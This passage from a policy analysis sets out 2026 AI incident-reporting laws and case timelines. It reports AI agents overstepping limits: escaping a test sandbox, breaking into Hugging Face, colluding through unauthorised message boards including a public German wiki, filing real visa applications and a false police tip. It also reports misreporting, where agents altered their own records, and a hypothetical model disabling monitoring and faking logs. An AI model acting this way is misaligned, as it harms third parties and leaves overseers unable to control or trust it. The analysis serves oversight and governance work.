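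Realism made the Mythos 5 result more alarming. AISI had few events to count and was unsure what the model understood, but the maintainer was real, and only human vigilance had stopped the code. The case also weakens the comparison with an actor, because even if Mythos 5 was playing a role, it involved a real person who had not agreed to take part. If models cannot reliably tell role-play from real life, their behaviour in fictional scenarios deserves more weight than Summerfield and colleagues gave it.

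Intent is the hardest criterion to apply and may be the least useful on its own. The project's users would have suffered the same harm whatever the model believed about the maintainer. Intent matters mainly because it helps predict what would fix the problem. If the model had made an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the misbehaviour. In the replay, information alone did not stop it. The model's persistence after correction was therefore the main reason to treat an odd incident as evidence of a lasting fault.

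### Does anyone set a threshold for behaviour?

Published limits on model behaviour are rare. xAI's 2025 framework had one, which required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. This limit is easy to check, but it covers only one kind of dishonesty on one benchmark, and a model that behaves like Mythos 5 could meet it.

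Anthropic argues its case in prose instead. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". In a later report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned release so far but acknowledged that it sometimes took "concerning actions" to get around obstacles. A model that misbehaves less often can still do more damage if it is more capable.

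Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from separate claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Unlike a single rate, this approach can account for severity and safeguards, but it gives outsiders no result that would force the company to change its mind. METR reviewed that part of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing.

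AISI hasn't proposed a rate either. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. A company that followed this recommendation couldn't dismiss a bad result on those grounds alone, but the recommendation doesn't specify what the company must do next.

The EU's Code of Practice sets no numerical threshold for propensities. California's SB 53, however, singles out cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One such event is enough, but the law excludes tests designed to elicit this deception. Mythos 5 deceived a stranger during a government institute's test of its hacking skill, which does not obviously fit the law's description.

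## Which results and incidents must be reported by law?

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU mostly require a report once a model has caused serious harm. They make almost no use of the criteria people argue over in a case like Mythos 5, such as frequency and realism. Test results usually reach officials more slowly, often only when a company releases a model, and companies never have to report some of them.

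### Who has to report in California

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year count as "large" and have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

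The law's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not face a fine under it.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
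- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two further conditions.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also evade the control of its developer or user, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

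The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A company therefore can't claim the exclusion on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

Under these rules, a developer must report a loss of control that breaks one person's arm, but probably doesn't have to report one that causes $900 million in damage and injures nobody. This is because the most natural reading is that a catastrophic risk "materialises" only when the harm passes one of the two limits. The law also doesn't define "loss of control", so a company would have to decide whether the phrase covers a hacking agent that leaves its test environment.

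SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a second, slightly wider definition that also covers thefts of weights that cause property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

### The deception clause and its exception

Deception is the only one of the four events that a company must report even if nobody is harmed. The requirement applies only if the deception happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

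The exception covers only evaluations meant to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. It applies if testers give a model the chance to disable its monitor and lie about it, but not if a model fakes its logs during a test of hacking or biology, because the testers were trying to measure something else. It also doesn't cover ordinary training or the company's everyday use of the model, since neither is an evaluation. The exception applies only to the deception clause, so if a developer loses control of a model and the model injures someone, the developer has to report that even if it happened during a test.

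A company could still argue that a hacking test with a monitor in place is partly a test of whether the model will evade the monitor, since many tests have more than one purpose. It could also argue that "context" includes anything a model does during such a test, whether or not the testers expected it.

The exception has a sensible purpose, since without it a developer that looked hard for deception would have more to report than one that didn't look, and might run fewer tests as a result. But it also means that the best tests for finding deception are the least likely to lead to a report.

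The clause covers only deception of the developer, so it would not apply to a model that deceived an outside evaluator such as METR unless the model was also deceiving its developer.

The condition about catastrophic risk may be the hardest to apply, because the law doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. Someone who already thought the model was likely to deceive its developer could see a faked log as confirming an existing risk, while someone who had trusted the model could see a large increase. The developer makes this judgement first, usually with evidence that nobody outside the company has seen.

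### Deadlines and confidentiality

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents.

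The public can't read these reports because they are exempt from the state's public records law. Legislators were concerned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, it must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. There are few frontier developers, so that report may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

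### How test results reach officials without an incident

A capability result is never a critical safety incident by itself, however high the score. Two other duties can bring it to light.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are confidential, and officials may first learn from them about a model that the company is using but hasn't released. The summaries only have to cover risk from internal use, so a developer might not have to include an evaluation of whether customers could use the model to make a weapon.

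A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The company may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

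This is closer to the publication of test results that most people in the Verasight survey wanted, but it has gaps. A summary need not include the score. The duty covers only assessments under the company's own framework, so a test outside it may not appear. The company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that it keeps for itself or shares only with evaluators.

An employee, such as a worried tester, can sometimes disclose a result that the company has no duty to report. SB 53 protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk that they have reasonable cause to believe poses a specific and substantial danger.

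### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires incident reports starting the same day, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Both states copied California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, including the exception for evaluations. The laws differ in how sure a company must be before it reports and how quickly it must report.

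California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets this as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely happened. Illinois gives a company 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

New York's wording is less clear. The amending bill, A. 9449, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident from when they determine that it occurred *or* from when they have grounds for a reasonable belief that it did. Legislators probably meant whichever comes first, since the belief provision would otherwise have little effect. But the bill says "whichever occurs earlier" for a different deadline, and a company's lawyers could argue that its omission here was deliberate.

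Suppose a company has good reason to believe on 3 March 2027 that a critical safety incident has occurred, and confirms it on 20 March. The company must report the incident to Illinois by 6 March. Its New York deadline is also 6 March if the reporting period starts on the earlier date, or 23 March if the company may wait for confirmation. Its California deadline is 18 March if a well-founded belief counts as "discovering" an incident, or 4 April if discovering it means confirming it. Illinois could therefore receive the report 29 days before California does.

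Reporting incidents on reasonable belief is like using a lower limit in the alarm rule. Officials will hear about real incidents sooner, but they will also get more false alarms.

New York's reports go to a new office within its Department of Financial Services, while Illinois's go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Because the attorney general also enforces the Illinois law and could sue a company that reports an incident, companies there may be more careful about what they write.

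Both states exempt reports from public records requests. New York's first anonymised summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Both states can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under New York's tightened rule on internal-use summaries, a company needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule.

### The EU's serious incidents

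Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

In the Act as adopted in 2024, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. These are death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

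| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Its reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement, the root cause and any corrective action, much more than the short statement California requires. Signatories also have to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to report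 under Article 55 and must find another way to show that it complies.

The EU's definition covers more property damage than California's, because the damage only has to be "serious," with no billion-dollar minimum. It covers less deception, because a model's deception of its developer is not a serious incident unless it causes one of the listed harms, whatever it reveals about the model.

It is unclear whether incidents during internal tests must be reported. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. How this applies to an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory test and damages something outside is hard to know. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach.

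A test result that exceeds a company's own limit isn't a serious incident either. The Code deals with such results through risk acceptance criteria, which signatories must set and justify for each systemic risk. The criteria use the risk tiers described earlier, with a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. If a model doesn't meet the criteria, the company is supposed to reduce the risk before going ahead. It explains the criteria and the results in a report on the model, which it gives to the AI Office around the time of release.

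Officials may learn about an alarming result only after the company has decided what to do about it. The earliest notice required in the EU depends on how much computation a model uses, not on its evaluation results. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, enough computation for the AI Act to presume systemic risk.

### The federal process

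In September 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration's AI framework had no public standard for incident reporting, and that the state laws did not cover the Hugging Face incident. The White House acted in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted visa applications through a live government website.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. But its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident.

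A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. Its ten practices are all voluntary, and they include notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly.

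The guidance has a much lower threshold than any of the laws. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies exclude cases where the primary cause is an attacker's instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page.

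They also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. None of the state definitions of a critical safety incident includes near misses. The guidance does not yet specify how serious a control incident must be before each practice applies. It recommends that companies set their own severity scores, and lists a scoring system among the areas for future work.

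*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the federal guidance as the government's most detailed on securing the environments where companies test AI. The guidance also encourages companies to bring in independent auditors, who might notice incidents that the companies missed or played down.

Voluntary guidance like this could become binding through state laws. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. New York has a similar arrangement and also requires a copy of each federal report. In Illinois, the emergency management agency must designate at least one qualifying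 document.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see it? | Do internal tests count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovery of one of the four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or police or another authority for the 24-hour report | Only anonymised annual information | Yes, except for deception in a test designed to elicit it |
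| New York, RAISE Act | Same incidents, on determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or another authority as in California | Only anonymised annual information | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same incidents, on reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general, or another authority as in California | Only anonymised annual information | Same as California |
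| Internal-use summaries in all three states | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Usually every three months | State agency | No | Yes, if they form part of the assessment |
| Transparency reports in all three states | Release of a new or substantially modified model | At or before release | The public | Yes, with redactions | Yes, in summary |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious harm | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not routinely | Unclear before release |
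| White House announcement | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Federal officials | Unclear | Yes, judging by the case that prompted it |
| Federal key practices (voluntary) | Control incidents and near misses | No legal deadline | NIST, NSA and CISA | The agencies encourage it | Yes |

### Three invented events

Imagine a large developer in 2027 that is based in San Francisco and sells its models in New York, Illinois and the EU.

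In a weapons test, the company's unreleased model gets a high score of 68% on laboratory troubleshooting questions, and a trial with novices gives an ambiguous result, as in the earlier example. This isn't a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because the model hasn't hurt or deceived anyone. It also isn't a serious incident in the EU or a control incident under the federal guidance, because the model only answered testers' questions.

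If the company adds safeguards and releases the model, it must publish a summary of its assessment and give the AI Office a fuller account. If it keeps the model for its own researchers, it doesn't have to tell the public anything. State officials would learn of the result only if the company treated it as part of the risk from internal use.

**Deception in a test with no harm.** During a test of programming ability, a model switches off the company's monitoring software and writes false log entries to hide this. The testers weren't looking for deception, so the state laws' exception for tests that do doesn't apply. The company has to decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it decides so, it has 72 hours to tell Illinois, probably 72 hours to tell New York, and 15 days to tell California. If it decides the model was just taking a clumsy shortcut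 to finish its task, it doesn't have to report the episode to any of the three states.

If the testers had built the same situation to find out whether the model would lie, no state would require a report, even if the model had behaved identically. The EU would not require an incident report in either case. Both cases could be control incidents under the federal guidance if nobody had instructed the model to evade the monitor, but the guidance makes reporting them to the government voluntary.

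Suppose that during a hacking test, a model gets onto the internet and deletes a delivery company's records, causing $5 million in damage but no injuries. The loss is far below $1 billion, so none of the three states would require an incident report unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that met the conditions of the deception clause. According to GovAI, California officials came to a similar conclusion about the Hugging Face breach.

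The EU is more likely to require a report. The deadline would be 5 days if the event counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, or 15 days if it counts only as serious harm to property. The company could object that the model was still in testing and not yet on the market. The White House would expect to hear immediately. Under the federal guidance, the event is a control incident, and the company should also contact the delivery firm.

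If the model had instead deleted a hospital's records, and a patient had been injured because doctors could not see them, the state laws would probably apply. If loss of control of the model had caused the injury, the company would have to report it, even if it happened during a test.

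## Who was told, and when, in the incidents of 2026?

The invented attack on a delivery company closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies. OpenAI announced its role in the breach a day after discovering it. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also filled an obscure German wiki with messages to each other in May and June. OpenAI confirmed this the next day, although people at the company had apparently known about the posts for weeks.

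### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were supposed to work separately on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Instead, they left each other messages in a shared software service, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

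| Date | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, as far as is known |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI, which also sees some of the messages |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual activity | OpenAI's responders, who trace it to an ExploitGym run |
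| 4–6 July | The agents overload the shared service, and OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it | OpenAI's security team, then the maker of the service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public |
| 19 July | An alert warns of an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security team |
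| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The public |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | The public |

OpenAI staff had at least two chances to raise the alarm before the breach. The team that noticed the messages in late May could have done so, as could the responders on 27 June, who knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. When the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

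Real hacking incidents are hard to spot during a hacking test because staff expect to see agents trying to break into things. OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have led to a faster response. It also found that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

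Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told customers on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company didn't know which model the system used. Hugging Face had already reported the breach to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Each company had part of the evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with a third company. When the responders asked Hugging Face about the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after the breach. Hugging Face had also found the address of one of OpenAI's servers during its own investigation.

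In a statement published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". The statement was prompt, but some of it needed correcting. OpenAI described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be using it, but explained a week later that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI also said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR later found that the models had already worked out the answers and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Hugging Face's customers could act on the warning without these corrections, but anyone trying to judge what the models might do next needed them.

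Besides telling authorities in the EU, OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement, according to a spokesperson cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If the EU's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach ran from 20 July, OpenAI had to notify EU authorities by 25 July.

The Los Angeles Times reported that California's lawsuit alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The events of May and June could matter to that claim because they show what OpenAI's staff had seen before the company restarted its tests.

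### METR's investigation

OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They agreed terms on 29 July and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) four weeks later. They were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice with more data, and they spent six days there in total.

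They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another in the record of its work. All the cases they found were small experiments.

The investigation covered seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed that several other topics were out of scope:

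- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes worked.

OpenAI started its study period on 26 June because agents first gained administrator access to the shared service that day, and ended it on 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates make sense for a study of this one attack, but they leave out the signs that staff saw in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Agents running on a different research model took part in that intrusion. The model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI released in September, although OpenAI says the two had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour.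 The excluded intrusion therefore involved a model more closely related to a forthcoming product than the prototype that drove the Hugging Face attack was.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges knowing that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

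METR used the free access to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. It gave most of this work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but could not rule it out.

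*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who objected to the whole arrangement. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access, so they have to consider how closely they can scrutinize it without losing that access.

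Krueger's concern applies to any investigation on these terms, but METR checked the data it received. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. This check makes METR's account of the attack fairly reliable, but it doesn't help with the excluded questions, and the public soon had reason to ask about one of them. METR reported in a footnote that several researchers had told it the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and nine days later outsiders revealed one on the open web.

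### The wiki posts

OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, to share answers to their tasks and ways around the restrictions on them. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The dates come mainly from Willison and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), both drawing on the researchers' report.

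- **24 May:** Agents begin posting on the wiki.
- **2 June:** A moderator notices the posts and starts deleting them as spam.
- **16 June:** Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- **21 June:** Visitors using OpenAI's own network browse the wiki the way a person would. The edits stop the next day.
- **Late August:** Outside researchers discover the posts.
- **4 September:** The researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, publish their report. Reuters reports that OpenAI already knew.
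- **5 September:** OpenAI confirms the incident.
- **7 September:** The European Commission confirms that it has received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki.

The researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki and 18,000 across all sites. News reports differed on the number, and some gave the larger figure as the total for DseWiki alone.

It is less certain when OpenAI found out. The visits on 21 June and the sudden stop are good circumstantial evidence that somebody there had understood what was happening. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the posts for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied its lawyers had pressured them, but did not say in its statement when it had learned of the posts.

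If staff found the wiki on 21 June, they saw agents running a message board on a public website 20 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It isn't known whether they told the people who dealt with the alert on 27 June or the outage in July.

OpenAI's statements that summer were consistent with the wiki posts but did not disclose them. On 28 July, it said it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face breach. This could be true even if the company already knew about the wiki, because anyone could edit the site and the agents did not have to break in. On 26 August, OpenAI described rare cases in which agents had found unauthorised ways to communicate during training, and illustrated them with a hypothetical example. It did not mention that a volunteer in Germany had been cleaning up after such behaviour.

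### How different people classified the same events

| | Hugging Face breach | Wiki posts |
|---|---|---|
| The affected site | A security breach, which it reported to law enforcement | Spam |
| OpenAI | "An unprecedented cyber incident" | Misalignment similar to cases it had already shared |
| California's reporting law | Below the threshold, according to a state official | Not covered, according to press reports |
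| The EU | Received a notification | Received an incident report |

The California official, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

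That reading is plausible, but the public could not check it at the time. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that only the clause on deceiving the developer could apply, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Sixteen days after the hearing, METR reported that agents had altered parts of their own records. This evidence bears directly on whether a report was mandatory, but it took a voluntary investigation to produce it. Snow's conclusion may still be right, because Arnold and Llerena thought the clause's condition about catastrophic risk would be harder to meet.

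The state's later lawsuit does not contradict Snow. A company can be liable for harm that it had no duty to report.

OpenAI's classification of the wiki posts affected who was told and how soon. The company handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, which meant telling the victim and the public quickly. It had usually treated misalignment, where a model does something its developer did not intend, as "a research question" to discuss in system cards and other publications. These publications can take months to appear and don't have to name the website that a model used.

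In one event, agents stole credentials and ran their own code on another company's servers, and in the other, they posted on a site that was open to everyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that this difference is real. But the distinction does not hold if the question is what the models were likely to do next, because in both cases agents that should have been working alone found each other, pooled their work and helped each other get around restrictions. OpenAI wrote in August that unauthorised message boards were "at the heart of" the Hugging Face incident. On that view, the wiki was an early sign of the same problem.

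OpenAI also argued that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web pointed out that the company had signed the EU's Code of Practice, but agreed that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the Code's incident categories. OpenAI still sent the European Commission a report about the wiki. It may have decided that the wiki qualified, or it may have reported a doubtful case to avoid being accused of hiding it.

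The Commission would not tell journalists when the report arrived. If OpenAI learned of the posts on 21 June and the Code's 15-day deadline applied, the report was due by 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. In that case, European officials could have known about the message board two months before the public did. If the report arrived in September, the officials may have learned about the wiki from the news.

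Pat Ryan, a Democratic member of the US Congress, said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of any similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

### OpenAI's promise of a disclosure process

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, it promised to publish within weeks a framework for reporting misalignment. It would cover behaviour in training, evaluation and deployment, including cases that do not resemble security incidents but still reveal something about how models behave. OpenAI said it was working on this with dozens of government agencies, and was still notifying people its models had affected in less significant ways.

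This would cover events like the wiki posts, since OpenAI would no longer have to call an event a security incident before disclosing it. But under a voluntary framework, the developer still decides which misbehaviour is serious enough to report. Models in training constantly do unintended things, and most of them, such as looking up an answer they were supposed to work out, affect nobody else. Outsiders can hold the company to its own rules only if they know that an event took place.

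### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents after OpenAI's announcement in July. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days later, Anthropic reported the first three cases of unauthorised access and encouraged other developers to search their own records.

The search had missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR's investigation of the incidents. According to SecurityWeek, they showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system during a hacking test in January, a fourth case that nobody had noticed for about seven months.

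On 9 October, Anthropic published a longer list of unintended actions, including the visa applications that prompted the White House to demand immediate disclosure. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, Hoefer reports, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

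Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a police tip form. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms. According to Bot Mutiny, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

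The police had marked the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their complaint is reasonable even though the tip did no apparent harm. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and the police would have had no way of knowing that a machine had written it. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

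Anthropic used a lower threshold for publication in October than OpenAI had used over the summer, since a single false tip is less serious than 17,000 posts on somebody else's website. This doesn't show that Anthropic would have done the same in June, because by October both companies had seen the reaction to an incident that outsiders found first.

### How long each warning took

| Incident | Began | Developer or tester noticed | Published | Time to notice | Time from noticing to publication |
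|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board inside OpenAI | 12 May | About 26 May | August | 2 weeks | 2 to 3 months |
| Wiki posts | 24 May | Probably 21 June | 5 September | 28 days | 76 days |
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| UK AI Security Institute test | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August | 3 days at most | 7 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | 9 October | About 10 weeks | About 2 weeks |

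OpenAI's one-day delay for the Hugging Face breach is the shortest in the table, but it is counted from 20 July, when the company realised that its agents were responsible. By then, staff had known for about eight weeks that agents were messaging each other and reaching the internet, which the public learned only in August. Whether OpenAI was fast or slow depends on whether it should have warned people about the breach or about the behaviour that led to it.

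Anthropic took about ten weeks to discover the false tip, but then told the police and the public fairly quickly. A strict reporting deadline that starts at discovery would hardly have helped unless the law also required the company to monitor its tests.

The UK AI Security Institute noticed within three days that models had gone beyond the limits of its July test, because its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It contained the activity within about an hour and told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August. OpenAI (2026) published an account the next day. The same post disclosed an incident at Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for OpenAI. A fictional target in one test had the same name as a real website, and a set-up mistake had left the test connected to the internet, so the model attacked the real site. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, six days before publication.

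These two cases went more smoothly partly because the evaluators were separate organisations. A tester that finds a problem has to tell the developer, and once two organisations know about an incident, neither can easily keep it secret. When OpenAI's own staff noticed the message board in May, they did not have to tell anyone outside the company.

### What came out because an outsider noticed

The public would probably not know about the wiki posts if outsiders had not found them. OpenAI had apparently known for weeks and had published a long report about closely related behaviour without mentioning the wiki. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. If the agents had used a site that kept no such history, the researchers might have found nothing.

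Hugging Face caught the intruders and announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. OpenAI might have discovered their involvement anyway from the credentials its responders recovered. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own part in it.

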